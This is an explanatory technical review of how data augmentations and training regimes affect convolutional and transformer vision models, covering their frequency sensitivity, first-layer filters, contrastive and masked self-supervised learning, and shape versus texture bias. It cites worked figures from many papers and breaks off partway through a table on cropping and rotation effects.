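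Frequency doesn't explain everything. Yin and colleagues also trained a network with random noise that had the same power spectrum as the fog corruption. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency gratings, but its accuracy on the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs have most of their power at low frequencies.

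A network that ignores high frequencies also loses information it could use to classify images. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on photographs filtered to keep only the highest frequencies. The remaining detail was almost invisible to people, yet the networks labelled about half the photographs correctly.

### Noise over the whole image

The filters themselves also change. In *Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain*, Heravi, Aghdam and Puig (2015) further trained networks, already trained on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, on noisy copies of the images. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, 5, 10 or 20 grey levels. They froze the fully connected layers, so only the convolutional filters could change.

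In all three networks where it was measured, the average frequency response of the first-layer filters became narrower, so the layer passed fewer frequencies. Before the extra training, one CIFAR-10 network kept only 42.4% of its originally correct answers under noise of 40 grey levels. Afterwards it kept 83.7%, although it had never been trained on noise that strong. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 78.6% to 76.6%.

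Blurring the test images before giving them to the original network was less effective than the extra training. With a small Gaussian blur, the network kept 65.3% of its correct answers under the strongest noise. Under noise of a single grey level, it kept only 90.7%, compared with 99.7% without the blur. The extra training let the network tolerate noise without losing so much detail from nearly clean images. But the training changed all the convolutional layers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the first layer.

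Noise tolerance depends on how much signal a filter retains for the noise it lets through, so a narrower spectrum doesn't prove it either. Heravi and colleagues compare the Sobel filter, which weights its three rows by 1, 2 and 1, with the Prewitt filter, which weights them equally. They conclude that the Sobel filter tolerates noise better because it suppresses more of the high frequencies along an edge. But the Prewitt filter does slightly better in the case of a straight edge with a brightness step of 1 and white noise with a standard deviation of 1. The Sobel filter's response is 4 and its output noise is √12, or 3.46, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.15. The Prewitt filter's response is 3 and its output noise is √6, or 2.45, which gives a ratio of 1.22.

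### Erased patches and patches of noise

*Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) compared noise over the whole image with two changes confined to a square. Cutout replaces a randomly placed square with the average colour of the dataset. Patch Gaussian adds noise inside the square.

They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it on clean images and on images with 15 kinds of corruption. The mean corruption error divides the network's error on each kind of corruption by that of an ordinarily trained network, then averages the ratios, so values below 1 are an improvement. The last column leaves out the noise corruptions.

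| Training images | Accuracy on clean images | Mean corruption error | Without noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cutout, 12 pixels wide | 96.8% | 1.265 | 1.185 |
| Cutout, 16 pixels wide | 97.0% | 1.002 | 0.953 |
| Gaussian noise | 94.1% | 0.887 | 0.995 |
| Patch Gaussian | 96.6% | 0.797 | 0.858 |

Adding noise to the whole image made the network more robust, almost entirely to other noise, but less accurate on clean images. Patch Gaussian improved both robustness to noise and accuracy on clean images, and it also helped against other corruptions. The two sizes of Cutout gave very different results, so small gaps in the table are weak evidence. On ImageNet, Patch Gaussian lowered a ResNet-50's corruption error to 0.872 but also lowered its accuracy from 76.4% to 76.0%.

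Gontijo Lopes and colleagues also show first-layer filters and Fourier heat maps for networks trained in these ways. High-frequency filters are missing after training with Gaussian noise but present after ordinary training, Cutout and Patch Gaussian. The Cutout and Gaussian noise used for these pictures were stronger than those in the table. The Cutout square was 22 pixels wide instead of 12, and the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise ranged up to 1.0 instead of 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The Patch Gaussian settings were the same. The noise that lowered accuracy by about two percentage points was therefore much weaker than the noise that removed the high-frequency filters.

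Cutout preserves fine filters because it removes coarse and fine detail alike inside the erased square and leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged outside it. The heat maps suggest that it even encourages the early layers to use high frequencies. The network's errors also remain sensitive to those frequencies, which is consistent with its lack of robustness.

It is harder to explain why the network trained with Patch Gaussian kept its high-frequency filters. The noisy square was 25 pixels wide, so it covered at most 61% of a 32-by-32 image, and its noise had the same maximum strength as the whole-image noise in the pictures. Average noise power was therefore at least 39% lower, but in the linear theory this makes only a modest difference. Reducing the noise variance in the earlier example from 0.1 to 0.061 raises the final sensitivity to the fine band from 0.91 to 1.4, still far below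 the value of 10 without noise.

A linear network has to use the same weights in clean and noisy regions, but a nonlinear one can detect fine detail everywhere and reduce its effect in later layers where it looks like noise. The heat maps are consistent with this, since after Patch Gaussian training high frequencies strongly affected the first layer but had relatively little effect on the error rate. When Gontijo Lopes and colleagues tested the networks on only the high frequencies of each image, the one trained with Patch Gaussian was about as accurate as the ordinary one, whereas the one trained with whole-image noise did badly. A high-frequency filter in the first layer is therefore weak evidence that high-frequency noise will change the network's answer.

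### Blurred images

Blur removes fine detail without adding anything in its place. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of s pixels multiplies the amplitude of a grating of f cycles per pixel by

$$\exp(-2\pi^2s^2f^2)$$

With s = 4, a grating that repeats every 20 pixels keeps 45% of its amplitude, and one that repeats every 4 pixels keeps less than a hundred-millionth.

In the linear theory, blurring a random half of the images at each step makes gradient descent learn the fine band at half the speed but, unlike adding noise, doesn't change the final weight. The blurred images contain no information about the fine band, so they slow learning without moving the weight away from the value that fits the sharp images. The values in the table are for a blur that removes the fine band completely and leaves the coarse band unchanged.

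| Training images | Coarse band, 100 steps | Fine band, 100 steps | Fine band, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 1.0 | 3.9 | 10 |
| Half of them blurred | 1.0 | 2.2 | 10 |
| All with noise of variance 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The calculation also predicts that if training starts with blurred images and ends with sharp ones, sensitivity to the fine band depends only on the number of sharp steps, so a long enough sharp phase removes every trace of the blurred one. A nonlinear network could behave differently, because its final weights can depend on the order in which it learned things.

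Interest in training from blurry to sharp images again comes from research on infant vision. According to Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Vogelsang and colleagues found in 2018 that a network trained on progressively sharper faces could recognise faces across a wide range of blur. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* reports that this kind of training can also leave first-layer filters tuned to lower frequencies, which combine information over larger areas of the image.

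Training on blurry images first and sharp ones later mostly fails to make object recognition networks tolerant of blur. According to Yoshihara and colleagues, Avberšek and colleagues (2021) couldn't obtain blur tolerance this way but succeeded when they mixed blurred and sharp images throughout training. Yoshihara and colleagues found the same with AlexNet and 16 categories of objects. Their blurry-to-sharp network trained for 60 passes through the images, the last 20 on sharp images only, and was hardly more tolerant of blur than a network trained only on sharp images. Changing the learning rate and doubling the length of training didn't help.

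Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, describe a similar outcome in their earlier experiments, where networks could recognise blurred objects at first but quickly lost the ability as the images became sharper. Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, report that early blur helps a network learn categories, but faster or better learning doesn't require a permanent preference for coarse detail.

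Mixing blurred and sharp images throughout training has a clearer effect on the filters. Jang and Tong trained eight convolutional architectures on ImageNet with three amounts of blur, then used gratings to find each unit's preferred spatial frequency. Units preferred the highest frequencies in networks trained only on sharp images, intermediate ones in networks trained on mostly sharp images with some mild blur, and the lowest in networks trained on five levels of blur in equal proportions. In most of the networks, blur training also made units respond to a wider range of frequencies, especially in the middle layers. The networks trained with the most blur relied more on shape. They were also more robust to pixel noise, but not to fog or reduced contrast, much like the networks Yin and colleagues trained on noise.

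Yoshihara and colleagues found that mixed training shifted the first layer slightly towards lower frequencies. To measure the effect, they correlated the layer's responses to the sharp and blurred versions of each image, which gave an average of 0.76 in the network trained on sharp images and 0.84 in the network with mixed training. In later layers, the correlation fell in the sharp-trained network but stayed high in the mixed-trained one, so most of the difference between them arose after the first layer.

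Mixed training still produced about the same tolerance of blur even when the first layer consisted of fixed Gabor filters. Lower-frequency filters in the first layer may help, but a network doesn't need them to recognise blurred objects.

A network trained on 1,000 categories also had higher-frequency filters in its first layer than one trained on 16, perhaps because finer distinctions between objects require finer detail. But the larger set of categories came with many more photographs, so the labels may not be the cause. Chowers and Weiss compared true with random labels on the same images and found that labels had almost no effect on the energy profile.

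### Worst-case noise

Adversarial training replaces random noise with noise chosen to cause errors. For each training image, the software searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to label the changed image correctly. A common limit on the change to each pixel value is ε = 8/255, or 8 grey levels.

Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces the effect of random noise but gives no protection against worst-case noise. For example, the filter [0, 1, 0] uses one pixel, while [1/3, 1/3, 1/3] averages three. Random noise with a standard deviation of ε causes a root-mean-square change of ε in the first filter's output but only 0.58ε in the second's, because independent errors partly cancel. Worst-case noise shifts all three pixels by ε in the same direction, so both outputs change by ε. Edge filters are even more vulnerable to worst-case noise, which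 can change the output of [-1, 0, +1] by 2ε.

Adversarial training produces unusual first layers. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, compared the 3-by-3 filters of 71 publicly available robust models with those of the same architectures trained normally. The filters differed most in the first and deepest layers. The normal CIFAR models had varied first-layer filters, while almost all the robust ones had many filters that ignored neighbouring pixels and computed a weighted sum of red, green and blue at a single point.

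Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that these filters work as thresholds. Suppose such a filter passes on a pixel's brightness and the unit has a bias of -0.5. Pixel values of 0.40 and 0.43 both give a negative sum, which the unit replaces with zero, so a perturbation of 0.03 disappears. At a pixel value of 0.80, the same perturbation changes the output from 0.30 to 0.33. In pictures of one robust network's responses, the perturbation is gone from some regions and still present in others, as expected. The calculation with three pixels gives another possible reason for single-point filters, and both explanations could be true.

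The comparison has some limits. Some of the robust models had also trained on additional images, which their normal counterparts had not. The survey left out the first layers of ImageNet models because their filters are larger than 3 by 3, although Gavrikov and Keuper expect similar results there. In the other layers, robust and normal filters differed much less on ImageNet (a divergence of 0.01) than on CIFAR-10 (0.55). Gavrikov and Keuper think smaller networks and weaker robustness may partly explain this.

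The single-point filters also complicate the explanation by frequency. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training and training with random noise both made a network's errors much less sensitive to high-frequency gratings. But a single-point filter passes every spatial frequency equally, so the insensitivity must come from the thresholds, other filters or later layers.

More recent work has studied the images rather than the filters. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) finds that adversarial changes harm ordinary models mostly through the middle and high frequencies, and adversarially trained models mostly through the low and middle ones. So adversarial training shifts a network's weakness towards lower frequencies but doesn't eliminate it.

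A preference for low frequencies gives only limited protection against adversarial attacks. Under small adversarial changes, Jang and Tong's networks trained with strong blur labelled 12.0% of images correctly, compared with 4.5% for networks trained on sharp images. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) separates frequency preference from robustness more directly, by using filtered training images to give networks different frequency preferences and then attacking each network.

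## What do augmentations do when there are no labels?

When a network trains on labelled photographs, the labels set the task and augmentation only adds variety. Many vision models now learn from unlabelled images first, often through contrastive learning. In this method, augmentation is part of the task because it determines which differences between images the network should ignore.

### Matching altered copies

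Most contrastive methods follow the recipe of SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced. The software takes a batch of N photographs and makes two altered copies of each, by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring at random. The network turns each copy into a list of numbers, called its representation. Training rewards similar representations for two copies of the same photograph and different ones for copies of different photographs. If i and j are copies of the same photograph, the loss is

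$$\ell_{ij}=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two representations, which ranges from -1 to 1. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss depends on differences in similarity, and the sum runs over the other 2N - 1 copies in the batch.

Two photographs give four copies. Suppose τ is 0.5 and a copy has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and 0.2 to each of the other two copies. The fraction is 4.95/(4.95 + 1.49 + 1.49), or 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. Raising the similarity to the partner to 1 lowers the loss to 0.34.

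Researchers usually measure what a network has learned this way by freezing it and using labels to train a linear classifier on its representations. The classifier's accuracy is called linear accuracy.

### The colour shortcut

Two crops of a beach photograph both contain a lot of blue and yellow. Chen and colleagues showed that a histogram of pixel values is enough to tell which crops come from the same image. A network trained only on crops can therefore match them by colour and learn little about objects. Random colour distortion, which changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, makes this shortcut unreliable.

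Increasing the colour distortion from an eighth of its usual strength to full strength raised the ImageNet linear-probe accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained without labels from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. Labels already discourage the network from relying on overall colour, so distorting colour has less to add.

*Bootstrap your own latent* (2020) measured how much SimCLR depends on colour distortion. Without it, SimCLR's linear accuracy fell by 22.2 percentage points, and with crops alone it fell from 67.9% to 40.3%. The paper's own method, BYOL, lost 9.1 points without colour distortion and fell from 72.5% to 59.4% with crops alone. BYOL trains one network to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself, and never compares different photographs. The network therefore has to predict whatever information the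 copy's output contains, not just colour.

Colour distortion is less drastic than the Sobel filtering in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, because a network trained on colour-distorted images can still learn to detect the border between a red flower and green leaves.

Other shortcuts are harder to see. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Doersch, Gupta and Efros found in a network they had trained to predict the relative position of two image patches. The network used chromatic aberration, the slight colour fringes a lens produces.

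### A theory for simple augmentations

*A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) derives which filters are best for contrastive learning when the network and the augmentations are simple. The derivation starts from a version of the contrastive loss that uses squared distances between representations. Wang and Isola (2020) pointed out that such a loss has two parts, alignment and uniformity. Alignment measures how far apart the representations of two copies of the same image are. Uniformity measures how evenly the representations of all images are spread out.

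Torralba and Weiss replace the uniformity part with a formula that is easier to analyse:

$$L_U=-\frac12\sum_i\left[\log(\sigma_i^2+\epsilon)+\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\epsilon}\right],\qquad \epsilon=\frac{1}{2t}$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the representations along their i-th principal direction, and t is the inverse of the temperature. The variances must add up to 1, because otherwise the network could lower the loss by making all its outputs larger. For t = 1 and two outputs with variances of 0.9 and 0.1, $L_U$ is -0.32. With variances of 0.5 each, it falls to -0.5, its minimum. The uniformity part of the loss is therefore lowest when the network's outputs, rather than the pixels, are whitened.

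The replacement is exact, up to a constant, if the representations follow a Gaussian distribution and the batch is very large. In practice, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reached almost the same accuracy with either loss.

The theory also assumes that images are stationary, meaning their statistics are the same at every position. In large stationary images, the powers at different spatial frequencies vary independently from image to image, and the standard deviation of each power equals its average. Torralba and Weiss found that both properties hold approximately for CIFAR-10.

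Their first theorem covers shifts that wrap around the edge of the image, changes in brightness and contrast, and a blur that removes all frequencies above a cutoff. For these augmentations, an optimal representation consists of the image's powers at any K frequencies below the cutoff, each divided by its average over the dataset:

$$y_i=\frac{|\hat x(k_i)|^2}{g(k_i)}$$

In this formula, $\hat x(k_i)$ is the strength and phase of frequency $k_i$ in the image, and $g(k_i)$ is the average power at that frequency. The last step scales the whole list to unit length.

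None of the augmentations changes this representation. Shifting an image changes only the phases, which squaring removes. Brightening it changes only its mean, which has a frequency of zero and isn't in the list. Halving the contrast divides every power by four, so relative powers of 2 and 1 become 0.5 and 0.25. Both pairs become 0.89 and 0.45 when scaled to unit length. The blur leaves every frequency in the list unchanged.

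Dividing by the average power gives all the outputs the same variance. The final scaling to unit length changes this slightly because the outputs can no longer vary independently, so the result is only approximately white.

A small convolutional network can compute this representation. Its first-layer filters are sinusoidal gratings that, unlike Gabor filters, don't fade towards the edges. The network squares the filters' responses, averages them over the image, and rescales the averages in a linear layer. However, the theorem doesn't explain why contrastive learning is useful for recognising objects, because it doesn't single out any particular frequencies below the cutoff and applies to noise as well as to photographs.

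### Which frequencies get weight

The choice of frequency matters when no simple network can fully ignore the augmentations. In the second theorem, the augmentations are a wrap-around shift with added noise, a change of brightness and contrast, and any kind of blur. Sinusoids are still optimal, but the network must divide a limited amount of output variance among frequencies. Torralba and Weiss solve this with a "waterfilling" algorithm, named after a method for allocating power to communication channels.

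Each frequency k has a penalty $\lambda_k$, which is the average squared change in its power under augmentation, divided by the variance of that power across images. If the frequency already has an output variance of $P_k$, the benefit of adding a little more is

$$\frac{\epsilon}{P_k+\epsilon}+\left(\frac{\epsilon}{P_k+\epsilon}\right)^2-\lambda_k$$

The algorithm starts with every $P_k$ at zero and repeatedly adds a small amount to the $P_k$ of the frequency with the largest benefit, until the total reaches 1.

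If both copies receive independent white noise, the penalty is $4r+2r^2$, where r is the noise power divided by the image's average power at that frequency. (The paper's constants differ between two passages, but the dependence on r is the same.) Take three frequencies with powers of 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, a noise power of 0.02 at each, and t = 1:

| | Coarse | Middle | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average power | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
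| Penalty | 0.08 | 0.33 | 1.48 |
| Benefit of the first portion | 1.92 | 1.67 | 0.52 |
| Final output variance | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 0.79 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Sensitivity without noise | 0.58 | 2.3 | 9.2 |

The coarse frequency gets the first 5% of the variance, at which point adding more to it has the same benefit as adding to the middle frequency. The two then share the rest. When the total reaches 1, the benefit of adding more to either is 0.56. This is still above the 0.52 for the fine frequency, which therefore gets nothing.

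Sensitivity here is the weight on the frequency's power, or $\sqrt{P_k}/g_k$. Without noise, the three frequencies get equal variance and the network whitens fully. Adding noise makes it most sensitive to the middle frequency and unresponsive to the finest. Chowers and Weiss's formula for training with labels also gives partial whitening, but its cutoff depends on how long training lasts.

The theory's predictions are less certain for contrast changes and real crops. In the paper's derivation, a contrast change adds the same penalty to every frequency, so it doesn't affect which ones the network measures. But the derivation omits that such a change raises or lowers all the powers together. Including this would favour outputs that compare the powers at different frequencies, because the common change cancels. The first-layer filters could still be sinusoids, but the linear layer would need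 negative weights as well as positive ones.

Ordinary crops don't wrap around, so shifting one adds new content on one side and removes some from the other. Torralba and Weiss treat this as noise. Since the new content comes from the same photograph, its power probably falls with frequency much as the photograph's does. If so, fine detail would be penalised less than in the table.

### What the trained networks learned

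Torralba and Weiss tested the theory on small networks. Each had 256 first-layer filters of 11 by 11 pixels, followed by squaring or a ReLU, then averaging over the image, then a linear layer with 32 outputs. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and six synthetic datasets, mostly in greyscale. The synthetic images were either fractal noise, which has random phases and a power spectrum like that of photographs, or "dead leaves", which are overlapping simple shapes of random size and colour.

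With crops of 84% of the original size, the filters became sinusoids on all nine datasets. With most other augmentations, they became sinusoids or sums of a few sinusoids. Horizontal flips, for example, produced some filters that combined a grating with its mirror image. Even networks trained on pairs of identical copies learned sinusoids. Identical copies are perfectly aligned whatever the filters are, so the uniformity part of the loss alone must have produced the sinusoids.

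The networks trained on colour photographs also learned sinusoids, each responding to only one of three combinations of red, green and blue: overall brightness, red against green, or blue against yellow. The theory predicts this because these combinations are approximately uncorrelated in photographs, while red, green and blue are strongly correlated.

The main exception was a combination of horizontal flips, crops that vary in size and proportions, and nonlinear colour changes, similar to the augmentations in the best-performing methods. Networks trained with these had much more localised filters. Torralba and Weiss suggest that such filters give better alignment, and resizing is one possible reason. Doubling a crop's size turns a grating that repeats every 5 pixels into one that repeats every 10. A sinusoidal filter tuned to the first grating hardly responds to the second, but a more localised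 filter responds to a wider band of frequencies, so its response should change less.

Contrastive training clearly improved recognition compared with random weights, but partial whitening accounted for most of the gain. Torralba and Weiss compared their networks with a linear method that projects each image onto the 32 strongest principal components and divides each by $\sqrt{\lambda+0.1}$, where λ is now the component's variance. With this method, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as with the trained ReLU networks for most augmentations. The strong augmentations were again an exception, because their localised filters gave the network an advantage over partial whitening.

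Partial whitening also helps explain why synthetic images are useful for training. When Torralba and Weiss trained on other datasets and tested on CIFAR-10, accuracy was higher if the training images' power spectrum was closer to CIFAR-10's.

A lower loss didn't always mean better recognition. In one network trained with crops, the filters moved to higher frequencies as training continued. Accuracy peaked after about 100 passes through the images and then declined, even though the loss kept falling. When many sets of frequencies give equally low loss, the length of training can determine which one the network learns.

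Torralba and Weiss conclude that augmentations may help more by guiding a network towards partial whitening than by teaching it to ignore particular changes. Their evidence is good for simple augmentations and networks with one hidden layer, whose accuracy is far below the state of the art. It is weaker for the augmentations used in practice, because those produced localised filters and beat partial whitening.

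### Predicting hidden patches

Masked prediction is another way to learn without labels. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hide a random 75% of the patches in each photograph and train a vision transformer to reconstruct the missing pixels. Contrast can then matter in the prediction target as well as the input, because the software can normalise the pixels the network must predict while leaving its input unchanged.

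For each hidden patch, He and colleagues subtract the mean of its pixels and divide by their standard deviation. Without this step, high-contrast patches dominate the squared error. If a network predicts only each patch's average brightness, its mean squared error is 1,600 on a patch with a standard deviation of 40 and 16 on a patch with a standard deviation of 4. After normalisation, the error is 1 on both, so learning faint patterns reduces the error as much as learning strong ones.

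Normalised targets raised ImageNet accuracy, measured after further training with labels, from 83.3% to 83.6% for a small transformer, from 85.1% to 85.9% for a larger one, and from 86.2% to 86.9% for the largest. They also improved object detection by 0.5 to 0.8 points. In labelling each pixel by the kind of object it belongs to, they raised the score by 1.8 points for the larger transformer but only 0.1 for the small one.

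In a related test, He and colleagues made the network predict only the 96 strongest principal components of each patch, and accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.6%. They take both results as evidence that fine detail is useful in the target. The principal-component test is more direct evidence, because dividing a patch by its standard deviation scales all its frequencies equally. Normalisation favours fine detail mainly by removing the patch's mean and giving more weight to low-contrast patches.

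In *Masked Feature Prediction for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2021) found a larger effect when the network predicts edge directions instead of pixels. Its target is a histogram of oriented gradients. To compute this, the software measures the direction and strength of the brightness change at each pixel, adds up the strengths in nine ranges of direction within each 8-by-8-pixel cell, and scales the resulting list to unit length. For example, if there were only two directions, strengths of 30 and 40 in one cell and 3 and 4 in another would both become 0.6 and 0.8.

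| What the network predicted before training with labels | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Nothing (trained with labels only) | 81.8% |
| Pixel colours | 82.5% |
| Gradient histograms, not normalised | 82.2% |
| Gradient histograms, scaled to sum to 1 | 82.8% |
| Gradient histograms, scaled to unit length | 83.6% |

Unnormalised gradient histograms were slightly worse targets than pixel colours, which Wei and colleagues normalised only with constants for the whole dataset. Using normalised histograms as targets gained 1.8 points over training with labels alone, and 1.4 of those points came from scaling each histogram to unit length.

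Wei and colleagues also point out that pixel colours can be impossible to predict. For example, nothing in the visible part of one photograph showed whether a hidden balloon was red or black, so a reasonable guess still produced a large error. In heavily textured areas, the network produced a blur when trained to predict pixels but captured the main edge directions when trained to predict gradients.

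Masked prediction depends much less on augmentation than SimCLR does. He and colleagues' larger transformer reached 84.9% accuracy with random crops, 84.3% when colour distortion was added to the crops, and 84.0% without any augmentation. Hiding different patches each time already varies the input, and the network never has to match crops, so it can't learn to match them by colour. But cropping still made the representations considerably easier for a linear classifier to use. Its accuracy was 73.5% with crops and 65.7% without augmentation.

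### Do large models need hand-made augmentations?

Moutakanni and colleagues retrained DINOv2 to test whether colour changes and blur help because the network learns to ignore them or because they make the training set more varied. DINOv2 learns both by matching altered copies of an image and by predicting hidden patches. In one version, the two copies of an image received different random changes, as usual. In another, called "Shared", the copies had different crops but the same colour changes and blur. This kept the variety but no longer trained the network to match differently coloured copies.

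Both versions exceeded 80% linear accuracy on ImageNet after training on datasets of about 1 million to 140 million images, with the usual version somewhat ahead. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than learned invariance, especially with large datasets. But the experiment didn't fully separate variety from invariance, because the network in the shared version was still fairly insensitive to the changes without being directly trained to be. The average cosine similarity between altered copies of an image was 0.64 in that version, compared with 0.69 in the usual one.

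They also trained a version using only fixed-scale crops and hidden patches on ImageNet-22k, a larger collection of photographs than ImageNet. It reached 84.0% linear accuracy on ImageNet. I-JEPA, the best earlier model in their comparison without hand-made colour changes, reached 79.3%, but it was trained only on ImageNet. A network can therefore learn good representations by matching crops without colour distortion, even though SimCLR failed under similar conditions. The larger dataset, the longer training, the method itself, or a combination of these could explain the difference.

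The version with only crops also did better than the usual one on five of six sets of satellite and medical images, kinds of image that weren't in the training data. On one set of chest X-rays, it scored 82.5, compared with 80.0 for the usual version. On traffic signs, however, a version with resized crops but no colour changes or blur scored 76.3, while the usual version scored 80.3. The best augmentations therefore depend on the images and the task.

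More recent work hasn't settled the question. *Clustering Properties of Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports that removing any single augmentation made its method's representations cluster better. It suggests that removing all of them would work well with enough data, but leaves this for future research. A review, *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), still lists reliance on hand-made augmentations as an important limitation of the approach behind DINOv2.

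## Which augmentations favour texture, and which favour shape?

Tests on images whose shape and texture conflict, like the one Lu and colleagues used, have shown that some common augmentations push networks towards texture and others towards shape. Accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't show which cue a network uses, because a photograph of a cat contains both an outline and fur, and a classifier can get the label right from either.

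### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, compared people with four ImageNet networks on silhouettes and edge drawings. The networks did much worse, but they had never trained on drawings, so unfamiliarity could explain the gap. The researchers then made 1,280 cue-conflict images by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another. They took the shapes from 160 photographs of objects in 16 categories and the textures from 48 pictures of things like elephant skin or rows of bottles. All four networks had classified every source picture correctly.

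Given an image of a cat with elephant skin, a ResNet-50 assigned "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. Across the whole set of images with conflicting shape and texture, people chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

These percentages are the shape bias, which leaves out every image that a network classifies by neither cue. Invented counts for 1,000 images show what this can hide:

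| | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 200 | 600 | 200 | 25% |
| Network B | 100 | 300 | 600 | 25% |
| Network A after augmentation | 200 | 200 | 600 | 50% |

Networks A and B have the same shape bias, although B recognises half as many shapes. The augmentation doubles A's shape bias without helping it recognise any more shapes. The numbers of shape and texture answers are therefore worth reading alongside the shape-bias ratio. Later papers, including *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), question the test.

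### Training on stylised photographs

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet to test whether the training images cause the preference for texture. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept the photograph's label. A lemur might have the brushwork of a seascape, so its texture no longer helps identify it.

The repainting method, adaptive instance normalisation, works much like contrast normalisation, but on the responses of a pretrained network instead of on pixels. For each filter, it computes

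$$z=\sigma_s\,\frac{c-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}+\mu_s$$

where c is the filter's response at one position in the photograph, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of its responses across the photograph, and $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are those for the painting. A second network turns the new responses back into an image. Suppose a filter for fine stripes has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in the photograph, and 30 and 12 in the painting. A response of 14 becomes 42, and a response of 6 becomes 18. The strongest responses stay where they were, which helps to preserve outlines, but the overall amount of striping now comes from the painting.

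A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. The test images were made with a different style-transfer method, so the network hadn't just learned the quirks of one method. Geirhos and colleagues also checked that local texture no longer identifies the objects in the stylised images. A network limited to 9-by-9-pixel patches had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary photographs. When it was trained and tested on stylised images, that figure was only 10.0%.

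Training on stylised images alone lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs gave an accuracy of 76.7%. That network was also a better starting point for object detection, with a score of 75.1 compared with 70.7.

### Cropping

Stylised paintings are an extreme form of augmentation. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) measures the effects of ordinary ones, starting with cropping. It compares centre crops with the random crops in the standard ImageNet recipe, which cover 8% to 100% of the photograph.

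| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | Accuracy, random crops | Accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Random crops lowered shape bias in all four networks. Hermann and colleagues had predicted this because crops cut through outlines. A square crop covering 8% of a square photograph's area is 28% as wide as the photograph, so if a cat fills the picture, the crop may contain only fur. The crop is still labelled "cat", and fur predicts that label in nearly every crop, while the outline of the whole animal is rarely visible.

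The lower accuracy of models trained with centre crops probably doesn't explain their higher shape bias. Across 16 high-performing architectures trained in the same way, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias. Inception-ResNet v2 also gave more shape answers with centre crops at every stage of training.

Raising the minimum crop area in steps from 8% to 64% of the photograph increased a ResNet-50's shape bias and reduced its accuracy. This change raises the average crop from 54% of the photograph to 82%. The usual, more aggressive cropping therefore favours texture.

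Shape bias is hard to compare between studies because training recipes differ. Geirhos and colleagues first reported 42.9% for AlexNet, but later got 25.3% from a PyTorch version trained with standard random crops. The ordinary ResNet-50 in Lu and colleagues' work on infant vision had a shape bias of 34%, compared with 19.5% here.

### Colour distortion, blur and noise

Hermann and colleagues then added one augmentation at a time to a ResNet-50's training, applying it to a random half of the images. The table gives shape and texture answers as shares of all the cue-conflict images. The last column comes from a second set of networks, trained with centre crops and without mirror images.

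| Added augmentation | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Shape bias, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% | 25.2% |
| Quarter-turn rotations | 10.8% | 45.1% | 19.4% | 75.7% | 19.1% |
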